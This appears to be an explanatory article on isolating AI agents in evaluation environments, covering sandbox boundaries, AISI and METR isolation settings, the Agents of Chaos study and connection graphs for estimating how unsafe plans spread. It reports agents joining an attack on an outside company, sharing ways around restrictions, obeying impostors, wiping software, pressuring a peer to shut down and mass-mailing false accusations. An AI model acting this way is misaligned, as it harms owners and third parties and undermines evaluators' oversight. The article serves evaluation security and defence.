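# Isolating AI agents from one another in evaluation environments

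## What an evaluation platform separates, and why

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. To find out what an agent can do, or what damage it might do, evaluators give it a task and a computer where it can execute code, keep files and sometimes use a network. One agent's attempt at one task is called a run. Evaluation platforms commonly launch runs in batches, and the runs in a batch often share physical machines, networks and supporting software. Isolation is the set of technical barriers that keep each agent from affecting the underlying machine, outside systems, the program that grades it, and the other agents.

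These barriers can fail. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI evaluation found one another through the cache of a shared package repository, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company.

### One command, from model to sandbox and back

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, maintains an open-source evaluation framework called Inspect. It is a convenient example because other evaluators use it and its documentation is public. *Sandboxing*, the documentation's section on isolation, includes a sample task in which the model has to say whether a file named "bar.txt" is in the current directory.

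The harness, the trusted program that runs the evaluation, sends the model this question and a description of one tool, which lists files. The model cannot list files itself, so it generates a structured request that names the tool and fills in the parameters. Inspect then calls the function, as AISI explains in *Custom Tools*. The function runs in the harness's process, but it passes its one risky step, the shell command, to the sandbox, the restricted environment where an agent's commands run. The sandbox returns the output and a flag for success or failure. The harness sends the output to the model, which either requests another command or answers. At the end, a scorer, the program that decides whether the agent completed its task, compares the answer with the expected one.

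The platform reports a timeout or a refused permission to the model, which may try something else. An unexpected fault, such as a lost connection to a remote container, ends the run with an error that is not reported to the model.

Evaluators trust the harness, the scorer and the host's operating system to work as designed, and the isolation depends on their doing so. Evaluators should not trust the model's requests, any process inside the sandbox, or anything that comes out of it. The boundary between the two is easy to misplace, because configuring a sandbox does not move a tool's code into it. Only the work that the tool sends through the sandbox interface runs there. Switching off a container's network, for example, does not stop a custom tool or a web-search tool that connects to the internet from the harness's side.

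*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a post AISI published in August 2025, defends keeping the harness outside the sandbox. With this design, nothing happens in the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. Evaluators can also change an environment's features and permissions separately from the model, and tighten them as models become more capable. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in software agents, makes the opposite choice. Its agent program runs inside the container and has to reach a hosted model, so the container needs a network connection. For that reason, the benchmark's documentation does not claim network isolation. When the harness is outside, the agent can work even if the sandbox has no network connection.

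This arrangement does make the harness a more attractive target. AISI describes a possible future risk in which sandboxed agents use injection attacks to try to reach Inspect's Python code. The harness also normally holds the key used to authorise and bill model calls. AISI's *Extensions* describes one mitigation, a separate proxy that holds the real key so that Inspect never has it.

### Machines, networks, identities and storage

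A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host and every other container on it, so it starts quickly and with little overhead. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. A microVM is a small, fast-starting VM. According to a University of Cambridge guide to microVM sandboxes, an agent inside one can reach the files of one project, container software that exists only within that VM, and whatever outbound network the policy permits. It cannot reach the host's processes, the host's other containers, or any secrets that the user has not passed in.

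Evaluators need to decide on network access separately. A sandbox may have no connection, a private network that links a few machines, or a route to the internet. Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. Inspect's automatically generated container configuration turns the network off, but a custom configuration replaces all of those settings, and the underlying Docker software then allows outbound internet access unless the evaluator blocks it again.

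Identity means the passwords, tokens and keys by which other systems recognise a program. If a hundred runs present the same token to a database, the database cannot distinguish them, and nobody can revoke one run's access without revoking access for all of them. A workload identity is a credential that identifies a single run or agent. The credential's location also matters. In the Cambridge set-up, when a user signs in to a model provider from inside the sandbox, the session token stays on the host.

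Storage may be deleted with the sandbox or outlast it. A persistent volume survives when the machine attached to it restarts or is replaced. If two containers mount the same volume, each can read what the other wrote. AISI's documentation includes an example of such a shared volume for evaluations in which one container needs to supply data to another.

### Five boundaries

An evaluator uses these parts to build five boundaries: between the agent and the host, the agent and the outside world, one agent and another, one run and a later run, and the agent and the scorer.

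Most people use "sandbox" to mean the boundary between the agent and the host. When AISI compared two simulated networks for cyber testing over 122 runs, it used VMs to isolate the agents from its other infrastructure. The evaluator can undo this boundary through configuration, and the agent then needs no special skill to cross it. If a container mounts a host folder with write access, the agent can change files outside its sandbox, so Inspect blocks such mounts unless the evaluator explicitly overrides the block. That check covers only mounts, so a container with administrator privileges over the host, or access to the host's Docker controls, remains dangerous.

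The *Security Model* of gVisor, a sandbox that puts a second kernel layer between a program and the host, points out that an attacker does not need to break out of a container if a vulnerable service is reachable over the network. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, sensibly limits such access on its own platform. A task cannot grant itself internet access when the settings for the whole evaluation forbid it, and a task with internet access still cannot use it to reach anything inside METR's own cluster of machines.

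Separating agents from one another starts with deciding how many sandboxes to create. OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, offers one container per agent, one per session, or one that all sandboxed sessions share. Inspect creates a new sandbox for every run. This prevents direct interference, but separate sandboxes can still be connected through a shared service, meaning any system that several of them can reach, such as a package store, a cache or a chat server. An unintended channel is any path through which supposedly separate agents can pass information.

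Separating a run from later runs means controlling what it leaves behind. *Sandbox Execution*, from the documentation of EvalScope, another evaluation framework, describes using a pool of long-lived sandboxes for simple coding tests and a separate sandbox per task for longer agent work. The pool saves start-up time, but its runs stay separate only if the sandboxes are cleaned between uses. AISI warns of a more serious case, in which an agent with write access to the host alters the configuration file for later runs, giving them more privileges than the evaluator intended.

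*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an isolation failure as an agent and evaluator sharing an environment, or even a process, so that the agent's changes can corrupt the grading. The researchers built an automated auditor and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The 219 flaws it found fall into eight classes, and poor isolation is only one of these, so the figure overstates the isolation problem. The results still show that a score can mean little when an agent can influence its own grading.

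*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) argues that telling an agent not to look at the answers is not enough, because nothing forces the agent to obey. The benchmark removes the answer key and the grading code from each task package before the agent starts. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which agents build other agents, also separates the agent from the answers in time, starting the environment with the full evaluation data only after the agent's container has halted.

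The five boundaries are largely independent, so a claim that an evaluation "is sandboxed" means little unless it specifies what the agents are isolated from. *DreamBench-SWE* is unusually careful about this. Its documentation claims that the containers hold none of the hidden answers, but expressly does not claim that the agents had no network route to anything else.

### AISI's three axes

AISI's sandboxing protocol instead classifies isolation along three axes, each with numbered levels. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host system or compromising it. Network isolation controls the model's interactions with external systems, including the internet. AISI offers three Inspect plugins to implement these choices: Docker Compose for ordinary sets of containers, Kubernetes for larger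 and more complex environments, and Proxmox for VMs in high-risk evaluations.

The host and network axes correspond closely to the first two boundaries. Tooling affects all five, because an agent that cannot execute code has far fewer ways to cross any of them. The axes describe how tightly a sandbox is closed, but not whom it separates the agent from. An evaluator could choose strict settings on the host and network axes and still attach the same writable volume to every run. Evaluators can therefore use the axes to decide how strong the isolation should be, and the list of boundaries to check that none is missing.

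### Interacting agents and parallel runs

Some evaluations deliberately put agents together to see how they negotiate, cooperate or attack one another. Others launch independent runs at the same time only to save time. Isolation serves a different purpose in each, though the two can look identical on a dashboard.

When agents should interact, their communication is part of what the evaluator measures, so the isolation boundary goes around the whole group. It confines the interaction to channels that the evaluator can record, and keeps the group away from other groups and the outside world. For example, fifty teams of four agents need open channels within each team and none between teams. Boundaries inside a team are still useful. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that one agent's message should remain a bounded contribution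 and not become an unverified control signal for the others. Independent runs should have no channel between them. Even a friendly hint from one to another is a fault, because the evaluator will count the two runs as separate evidence.

### Compromise and crash

A crash stops work, and a compromise gives someone else control of a system or its data. Either can spread, and a failure domain is the set of agents that a single fault can stop or compromise.

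Compromise can spread through any channel that connects the agents. In a survey of research on multi-agent systems, Jing and colleagues describe how one agent's malicious instructions can pass to others in ordinary messages and then persist in summaries and shared memory. Memory makes recovery harder because stopping the first agent does not remove what it stored.

AISI wrote in 2025 that its primary concern at the time was agents accidentally damaging infrastructure. For example, an agent may fill the memory of a machine that other runs depend on. Evaluators therefore cap each container's resources (AISI's example allows one processor and half a gigabyte of memory) and limit how many sandboxes run at once. The caps are imperfect. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which presents a security-tested kit for evaluating coding agents, cites evidence that containers can use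 host resources that are not counted against them. Memory caps also don't protect against stolen credentials.

A crash can also distort results. If the platform retries every failed run, an agent that did badly gets another chance, and the benchmark ends up scoring the best of several attempts. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* retries only failures that it can attribute to the infrastructure.

### Why a leak spoils the score

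Isolation would matter for measurement even if no agent could do any harm. Many reported figures are based on the assumption that attempts are independent. The benchmark τ-bench, for instance, uses pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, this equals *p*^*k*, which is one in eight for *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 3. If the first run instead passes its answer to the other two, and they copy it whether it is right or wrong, all three succeed half the time. The agent then looks four times as reliable, although it is no better at the task.

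*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) demonstrated the mechanism in a controlled replay with fixed tool calls and no live model, so that only the evaluation set-up could change the result. In each pair, run A asked a local service to write a value after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Run B then started with fresh task files and was scored on the value in the service. When both runs used the same service state, A changed B's score in 150 of 200 pairs, which were all the pairs with a nonzero delay. With no delay, B's start-up overwrote what A had written. A changed B's score in none of the 200 pairs when each run stored its value under a separate key, or when the evaluator waited for A's write to finish, restored the service and checked it before starting B.

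The interference was built in deliberately, so these counts don't measure how often it happens in practice. The replay does show that fresh files for each run are not enough if a service behind them keeps state from the previous run, and that a reset can come too early.

Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent evaluations. For eight, it explicitly describes how state is reset or deliberately retained. For only three does it include explicit evidence for treating runs as separate observations, and for six it omits what happens to unfinished work when a run ends. One reviewer coded the hand-picked set, and the private implementations may be better than their documentation. Still, for most of the ten, an outside reader can't confirm that the runs were separate.

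## The Agents of Chaos study, with one virtual machine per agent

In February 2026 a group based mainly at Northeastern University put six AI agents on separate virtual machines and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes the platform and sixteen cases from it, and the group also published the chat logs. An outside reader can therefore trace what kept the agents apart and what connected them. Most of the evaluations that Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed do not allow this. The agents were long-running personal assistants, so there were no benchmark tasks to score and no batches of short runs.

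### Six agents and their machines

The agents ran on OpenClaw, which connects a language model to chat channels, tools, a file-based memory and a scheduler. By default, an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can access every local file, credential and service. The researchers instead rented a virtual machine for each agent from Fly.io, a cloud company, and managed the machines through a dashboard called ClawnBoard. Each machine ran day and night and had a 20 GB persistent volume and a web interface that required a token. An owner could then grant access one service at a time, such as read-only access to a calendar.

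An agent's owner configures it and can change or revoke its permissions. Everyone else who talks to the agent is a non-owner. Owners, non-owners and agents communicated on two servers of the group-chat service Discord, and each agent also had its own Proton email account.

| Agent | Model | Owner | Discord server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Kimi K2.5 | Chris | First |
| Flux | Kimi K2.5 | Chris | First |
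| Jarvis | Kimi K2.5 | Danny (fictional) | First |
| Quinn | Kimi K2.5 | Avery | First |
| Doug | Claude Opus 4.6 | Andy | Second |
| Mira | Claude Opus 4.6 | Andy | Second |

The paper describes a set-up in which each agent has its own machine, although one diagram allows for several agents on one machine. An overview page with the same title, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), also places Doug and Mira in separate environments even though they had the same owner.

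Each agent had unrestricted access to its machine's command line, in some cases with sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights. It could also rewrite its own instructions. OpenClaw keeps an agent's persona, operating rules and notes about its user in text files, and inserts them into the model's context at every turn, so an edit made in one conversation can alter the agent's behaviour in all later ones. The project's log dashboard, *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), counts 707 edits to text files of all kinds, including essays and daily logs, by three of the agents over 22 days. Only 71 of these were to the file that holds an agent's long-term memory.

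Two mechanisms could start an agent without a message from anyone. A heartbeat woke it every 30 minutes by default, with a prompt to work through a checklist, and a cron job ran a task at a set time. Scheduled tasks often failed to start until the researchers upgraded OpenClaw partway through the study. (The paper dates the upgrade to 10 February and Shapira's overview to 8 February.)

This design enforced the boundary between agent and host but deliberately left most of the other four boundaries from the previous section open. The virtual machines kept the agents off the researchers' own computers and separated each agent's files and processes from those of the others. But the agents could browse the internet, email strangers and post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their volumes kept everything between sessions because long-term memory was part of what the researchers wanted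 to study. The study had no automatic scorer to protect.

Although the agents were split between two Discord servers, Chris's and Andy's, email still connected them. A transcript in the paper shows a message from Doug, containing program code, in Ash's inbox. Separate machines also do not guarantee that agents start out independent of one another. According to the laboratory's page *OpenClaw AI Agents*, Flux got its initial set-up through a conversation with Ash rather than from a person.

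The researchers also went against the advice of OpenClaw's developers, who recommend against multi-user use and against letting untrusted people into channels like Discord. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this in a later web edition of the paper, where they call the platform a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system". Some of the failures below therefore come from a configuration that the developers had warned against.

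### Loops and overload

The work on loops began when two agents seemed to be stuck answering each other. Their owner took Flux down, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. After this false alarm, the researchers tried four ways to produce a real loop.

In the first attempt, a non-owner asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. In the second, each check altered the file Ash was supposed to watch. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. Ash's separate machine did not prevent this mistake, but it kept the scripts from affecting the other agents. On a shared machine without resource caps, the scripts would have competed with those agents for processor time.

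In the third attempt, Flux was asked to compare notes with Ash on Discord. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and publicly posted its source code so that the supposed copy could compare. The confusion lasted about six minutes. It came from how the shared channel labelled messages, so separating the machines further would not have prevented it.

In the fourth case, a non-owner told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. The first version of the paper reports that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The web edition, for which the researchers checked their cases against the logs, gives the duration as about one hour, after which the agents ended their own relay jobs. This correction makes the case considerably milder, but a non-owner still used an owner's computing budget on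 two machines at once, through messages that both agents had permission to send. A cap on messages or model calls would limit this kind of loop, but a virtual machine does not, because the activity on each machine looks ordinary.

Non-owners could also cause overload. One of them, Natalie Shapira, asked Doug and Mira separately to remember all their conversations with her, and each began a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. After the tenth, Andy confirmed that the email server had stopped providing service. Neither agent had warned him about the growing storage use.

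The failure was at the boundary between the agent and the outside world, since anyone could send the agent mail of any size. Separate volumes stop one agent's growing files from filling another agent's disk, but ten attachments of about 10 MB each take up only half a percent of a 20 GB volume. Shapira and colleagues do not identify the limit that the email server reached, so it is unclear from this case whether a separate mail service for each agent would have kept the others working.

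The four Kimi agents ran on separate machines but shared a model provider. When researchers asked Quinn about politically sensitive subjects, such as the sentencing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the provider's interface repeatedly cut off the answer with an "unknown error". Agents of Chaos treats this as hidden censorship. An outage or policy change at the provider could also have stopped four of the six agents at once, so they shared a failure domain for that kind of fault.

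### Orders from the wrong person

Many of the study's failures began with an agent doing what a non-owner asked. Doug and Mira listed directories, moved files and ran other commands for Shapira without involving Andy. Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the contents of nine, none of which concerned him. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email containing it. In each case the agent had legitimate access to the data and released it in an ordinary reply, which the virtual machine could not distinguish from a proper one. Ash's disclosures also exposed another agent's correspondence, because they included the message from Doug.

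In one case, the machine boundary contained damage to software but not news of the incident. Shapira had entrusted Ash with a fictional password by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After she approved the step twice, it reset its entire local email set-up and announced that the secret was gone. Chris had to reinstall the software, but the message was still in the mailbox on Proton's servers, which the local reset did not affect. Ash posted about the episode on Moltbook, and acquaintances outside the laboratory reported that another agent had put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Information could therefore cross the boundary around the whole group in both directions.

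The most complete takeover relied on a false identity. A non-owner changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and made privileged requests in a channel where Ash had already refused them. Ash checked the account's user number, which does not change with the display name, and refused again. The same person then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the name. Ash followed the impostor's instructions to overwrite the files that held its memory, persona and tool settings, change its own name and reassign administrative access.

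The identity boundary failed, and checking the permanent user number in every channel would have partly closed the gap. The separate machine mattered only after that failure. The files Ash overwrote were on its own volume, and the paper reports no loss of files belonging to Flux, Jarvis or Quinn. If the researchers had used OpenClaw's shared-container mode and given every agent write access to the others' files, the same instructions could have destroyed the other agents' memories too. This is an inference from the two designs, since the researchers did not run the attack on a shared machine.

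### What passed between the agents

Practices spread easily between agents. Doug had learned, with human help, how to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira. Its first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked some of Mira's requests. The two agents exchanged messages to work through the differences between their setups, and Doug posted a script for setting up a browser like its own. Mira eventually got the paper by another route that Doug had suggested. The exchange is good evidence that the machines were separate but that this did not stop knowledge from spreading. The software Doug had installed was absent from Mira's machine, and Doug could not install it there, but it could explain how, and Mira could run the commands itself.

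Doug also used the same shared Discord channel to warn Mira about Shapira, who had asked both agents to move a file. Mira had complied and Doug had refused. When Andy reminded the agents to handle their email, each posted a summary of its recent activity in the channel, and Doug pointed out that Shapira was making the same requests of both. Mira then said that it would stop complying with Shapira's file requests.

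Shapira and colleagues present this as cooperation that made the agents more robust, which seems fair. But it would contaminate an evaluation of how Mira alone responds to manipulation, because Mira's later refusals would partly reflect Doug's judgement.

In one harmful case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution", a set of rules for its Discord server, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. The document stayed on a public website where the researcher could keep editing it. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents were supposed to behave in particular ways, and Ash followed the new rules when reminded of the date. On one holiday it emailed Flux a manipulative message meant to make Flux shut down. Because Ash managed the Discord server, it was also able to enforce a list of bans that the researcher had planted, and it removed several people, including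 Shapira. Ash also sent Jarvis the link to the constitution without being asked.

Two boundaries failed here. Ash's persistent memory carried an outsider's instructions from one session to the next, which better protection of memory files could address. Its administrator role on Discord then gave those instructions effects well beyond its own machine. The virtual machines probably hindered the attack on Flux, though. Ash had to persuade Flux to shut down because Flux's processes ran on a machine that Ash did not control. On a shared computer, an agent with administrator rights could have ended them directly. The paper does not report that Flux complied, or that Jarvis acted on the constitution after receiving the link.

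The case about defamatory messages took place after the two-week period. Shapira again posed as Chris, told Ash about an invented emergency in which a named man was planning serious harm, and asked it to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its full contact list and others. Within minutes, several participants wrote to Shapira about the message. Ash also tried to post on Moltbook, but a temporary suspension unrelated to the experiment blocked it.

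The researchers designed this case to find out whether agents share judgements about people with other agents. They documented only that one agent sent false claims to many recipients and that people reacted. They describe no second agent repeating the accusation. Ash sent the claims by email, which it had permission to use, so a rule requiring the owner's approval for mass mailings would have limited the harm more than any boundary around the machine.

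### The attempts that failed

Some attacks failed, usually for reasons unrelated to the platform's barriers. In one, a researcher tried to get Ash to publish a fake system notice on Moltbook with hidden instructions for other agents. Agents that obeyed would have sent identifying information to an outside address and spread false claims about a data wipe. Ash decoded the hidden text and refused. It kept refusing through more than a dozen variations, including ones that put the instructions inside an image or added invented labels of authority. In a separate case, an agent declined to forge the sender's address on an email. Since the agents had internet access and working email, the model's refusal is the only barrier the paper describes in either case.

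Jarvis shared its virtual machine's storage with the program that handled its mail, so it could technically reach the stored emails without going through the normal mail interface. In one test, a non-owner pressed Jarvis to "correct" a bank account number directly in those files, and argued that a security-minded designer would have put the mail program on a different machine. Jarvis refused each time and continued to use only the mail interface. The argument about the design was still right, because giving each agent its own machine separates agents from one another but doesn't protect a service that runs on the same machine as an agent.

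Doug and Mira also resisted an email from a researcher who claimed to be the real Andy and said that an impostor had stolen his accounts. Their check was weak because they asked Andy's Discord account to confirm that it still belonged to Andy, and a thief in control of the account would have confirmed it too. They then compared notes and took their agreement as further confirmation. Although they ran on separate machines, both had relied on the same account, so their agreement added no evidence.

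Shapira and colleagues caution that a failed attempt does not show that an attack is impossible. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found the gap between channels.

### Did anything cross from machine to machine?

None of the sixteen cases describes an agent reading another agent's volume or running a command on another agent's machine. Agents affected one another through Discord messages, emails and a linked document, and only when the receiving agent acted on what it had read. Compromised instructions and manipulative messages did reach a second agent, which is a real exposure, but no case documents a second agent being taken over as a result. The cases therefore do not fully support the claim in Shapira's overview that a vulnerability in one agent "may propagate automatically to connected agents".

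No case in "Agents of Chaos" describes an attempt to break out of a virtual machine, so the absence of a crossing does not prove that the machines held under attack. The researchers were looking for failures that come from memory, communication and delegated authority, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt.

When the agents' set-up stalled, the researchers also let coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor work on it directly. Cursor logged in to Ash's machine remotely and helped the researchers give it browser access. One AI system therefore reached another's machine at system level, with permission and for maintenance. Anyone who copies this design would need to protect the maintenance logins and the dashboard as carefully as the machines themselves, because both can be used to bypass the isolation between agents.

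### What the study cannot measure

The researchers set out to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate how often they happen. They counted at least ten significant security breaches, but this count cannot be turned into a failure rate because the twenty people looking for failures were free to choose their targets and methods.

More importantly for isolation, all six agents had separate machines, so their losses can't be compared with those of agents sharing a machine in the same study. The arguments above about overwritten files and Flux's processes give reasons to expect that the virtual machines limited some damage, but no way to estimate how much.

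The agents relied on human help throughout the study. People started most of the agents' actions, installed missing software, restarted failed jobs and sometimes triggered heartbeats by hand. Even after the upgrade fixed the scheduler, the agents rarely created scheduled tasks unless their owners told them to. Less supervised agents might spread a bad instruction further or might stall sooner, but the study cannot show which.

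The two groups of agents also differed in too many ways to compare. The Kimi agents and the Claude agents had different owners and Discord servers, and different researchers tried different attacks on each group. Ash features in eight of the sixteen cases and Quinn in one. To measure the effect of separate machines, an experimenter would have to hold the model, permissions and attacks constant, place some agents on a shared machine and others on their own, and count how many agents each attack disabled or altered.

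## Deciding which agents may affect one another

In Agents of Chaos, agents influenced one another only through connections people had set up or left open. Discord was a deliberate link, but nobody had planned for an editable web page that could give Ash new rules. Evaluators can look for such connections before launch by drawing a graph of everything that can pass information to an agent. They can then mark the connections the evaluation needs and forbid the rest.

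### The connection graph

The graph has a node for every agent, every service that agents use, and every person who can instruct an agent or read its output. Arrows show which way information can travel. If an agent can write to a service, an arrow runs from the agent to the service, and if it can read from the service, an arrow runs back. If the arrows lead from agent A to agent B by any route, A can affect B.

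Suppose an evaluator launches four coding runs that should be independent. Each agent has its own sandbox, so a first graph of which agents can affect one another shows four unconnected dots. The evaluator then adds to the graph the cache from which all four install software. If the agents can only read from the cache, the arrows run from the cache to the agents, and no agent can reach another. But if an agent's request can change what the cache stores, the arrows run both ways and each agent can reach the other three, which makes twelve routes in total. The evaluator has to find out which graph is correct, because both set-ups look the same from inside a normally working sandbox.

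A log that agents write and only the evaluator reads does not link the agents to one another. It becomes a link if the evaluator lets a second agent search it for debugging, or pastes an extract into another agent's instructions. People also belong in the graph, because a researcher who answers questions from two agents can pass a hint from one to the other.

An agent can also affect later runs. A note on a wiki remains after the run of the agent that wrote it has ended, so the evaluator should draw an arrow from that run to every later run that can read the page. The same applies to any service that keeps its state between runs, as in Casheekar and Tangirala's replay.

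Agents can affect one another through public websites, which are easy to overlook because they are not part of the evaluation platform. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites a reconstruction of one wiki's revision history that found about 18,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems. In some of the posts, the agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. The news site CyberScoop reported that during AISI's 2026 cyber tests, one model sometimes left public messages or notes for another on the code-sharing site GitHub. An evaluator can treat the open internet as a single service that every connected agent can read and write. Any two agents with unrestricted web access are therefore linked, however well their machines are separated.

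The graph also has to include tools that bypass the sandbox's network settings. Some, such as web search or code execution, run on the model provider's computers. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, evaluators should treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

The supporting infrastructure can also reveal information. AISI put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox whose only outside connections were internal proxies for calling language models. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the team's research activity. Some of the clues were domain names in the network configuration and security certificates. This information came from the platform rather than another agent, but an agent that knows who is testing it may behave differently.

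Once the graph is complete, the evaluator marks each intended connection and its direction, then blocks all the others. For example, a cyber test may need a link between the agent's machine and a simulated victim. AISI recommends putting services that only need to communicate with each other on an internal network, which has no outside connection.

Listing allowed links is safer than listing forbidden ones, because a link that someone forgets to forbid stays open, and the evaluation may still appear to run perfectly. Forgetting to allow a link causes a failed connection, which somebody will probably notice. In the stricter mode of METR's platform, the evaluator's list of permitted hosts replaces any list in the task itself, and connections to a forgotten host fail during the run. METR therefore recommends a small trial run before a large batch.

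Wu and colleagues distinguish the paths that information could take from the contacts that actually happen. The connection graph shows only the possible paths, and its accuracy depends on how well its author understands the platform. They also audited public evaluation platforms for paths that the operators may not have intended, which requires testing the platforms rather than drawing a graph.

### Choosing how strictly to isolate

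The graph specifies which agents may affect one another. The evaluator also has to decide how much effort to spend on enforcing it. AISI's Engineering Playbook, a guide to building evaluation platforms, describes the principle for this as "matching containment to the risk of the work". That risk depends mostly on the model's capability, the danger of the task and whether the usual safeguards are on.

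Capability matters because a weak agent may never find a gap in the isolation that a strong one finds in minutes. AISI advises more secure sandboxes for more capable models and for higher-stakes evaluations. It also warns that evaluators can't easily predict how proficient a model will be with its tools, or whether it will pursue goals of its own. An evaluator who bases the level of isolation on last year's model may therefore set it too low.

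A task's danger depends on what the agent will practise. Fixing a bug in a small program and attacking a simulated company network may both need only a command line, but the second task produces working attacks that can damage real systems if they leave the sandbox. AISI increasingly runs evaluations that test whether an agent can escape its sandbox, and these need at least one boundary besides the one being tested.

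Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many providers add filters. Evaluators sometimes turn these safeguards off to learn what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. But refusals also protect the platform, as they did in two of the Agents of Chaos cases. Without them, the platform depends on isolation alone, so the evaluator should choose that isolation on the assumption that the agent will attempt whatever someone asks.

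AISI's sandboxing protocol turns these judgements into settings on three axes: tooling, host and network. A label such as T0.H2.N2 records the result, with a letter for each axis and a number for the level chosen on it. The three levels are separate decisions, and the numbers should not be added or averaged, because an agent on a very well-isolated host can still post to a public wiki if its network setting allows it.

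The label does not record what a sandbox shares with others, so evaluators also need the graph. AISI intends the senior person responsible for an evaluation and its technical leads to make the choice together, case by case. That seems right, since neither is likely to know both the stakes and the configuration.

METR uses two levels of isolation. At "standard", the sandbox is usually an ordinary container and the task sets its own network access. At "strict", the sandbox runs without special privileges, has an extra barrier between it and the host's kernel, and can reach only what the evaluator allows. METR recommends strict for any evaluation that can run that way. Evaluators then only have to determine whether something prevents strict isolation, which is much easier to get right than judging whether a task is dangerous enough to need it. But if an evaluator sets no level, the evaluation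 runs at standard unless the platform's operator has chosen otherwise.

An evaluator can mix isolation levels within one evaluation, but a single task can only raise the level set for the whole evaluation. Strict mode also refuses to start if it can't apply one of its controls. Both rules prevent someone from weakening the isolation without noticing. An evaluator can grant an explicit exception for tasks that need a graphics processor, because none of the hardened set-ups can give a task access to one, but that part of the sandbox then loses the extra kernel barrier. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR advises adding other safeguards, for example by removing internet access and having people approve the agent's actions, or by using dedicated machines.

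Even the strictest level limits only where an agent can go. METR recommends that a person also review the tool calls live and be able to end the run when the run is high-risk.

### Estimating how far a failure spreads

Evaluators can use the graph to make a rough estimate of how many agents one affected agent will affect in turn. "Affected" here means that the agent has taken up an unsafe plan, such as looking for the answer key instead of solving the task. The estimate multiplies three quantities:

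average number newly affected = reachable peers × chance of exposure × chance of adoption

A peer is exposed when it receives the plan, and it adopts the plan when it acts on it. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty agents can all reach one another, that each peer has a 0.2 chance of being exposed, and that an exposed peer has a 0.4 chance of adopting the plan. The first affected agent can reach 19 peers, so it affects 19 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.52 of them on average. If the evaluator splits the agents into groups of four with no links between groups, each agent can reach only three peers and the average falls to 0.24.

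If each affected agent affects more than one other on average, the plan can keep spreading until it runs out of agents. Chains tend to die out quickly when the average is below one. With these probabilities, the average exceeds one only if an agent can reach more than twelve peers.

Outcomes can vary widely around these averages. If the peers' outcomes are independent, the first agent has about a 21% chance of affecting no others even when all twenty are connected, and about a 22% chance of affecting at least one other in a group of four. Grouping also limits the spread from one affected agent to four agents, including the first, whatever the probabilities are, as long as there really are no links between groups.

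The formula simplifies the model that Wu and colleagues borrow from epidemiology. They write the average as *R*₀ = *dq*, where *d* is the expected number of times an affected agent passes on the unsafe plan before it recovers or someone stops it, and *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts the plan. In the example, *d* is 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 and *q* is 0.4.

They treat the first failure separately. If an agent has a probability *p* of starting an unsafe course of action at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one such start in *M* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. At a rate of one start in 10,000 decisions, twenty agents that each make 500 decisions have a 63% chance of at least one start between them. Training that makes such starts rarer lowers this chance but does not change the 1.52.

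The three-factor version leaves out how quickly agents recover, which can matter as much as the number of links. In Wu and colleagues' model, *d* is proportional to how long an agent stays affected. If monitoring halves that time, the average in the example drops from 1.52 to 0.76 with the same links in place.

It also counts each peer as exposed at most once. An agent that keeps finding the same plan on a shared board has several chances to adopt it. If the chance is 0.4 each time, three independent exposures raise the total to 0.78. Real exposures are not independent, though, and an agent that has refused once may be more likely to refuse again.

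Hubs cause a more serious error. If a coordinator exchanges messages with 19 workers that cannot reach one another, the twenty agents have 1.9 reachable peers on average, and the formula gives only 0.15. But if the coordinator is the affected agent, the figure is 1.52 again. In their survey, Jing and colleagues similarly find that network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. An evaluator should therefore calculate the spread from the best-connected agent as well as the average one. Widely shared services need the same attention, even though they are not agents.

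Finally, several agents can fail in the same way without influencing one another. Twenty copies of one model with the same instructions may each find the same shortcut independently. An evaluator who counts only how many agents misbehaved could mistake this for contagion and cut links that played no part in it.

### The RogueHandoff-20 experiment

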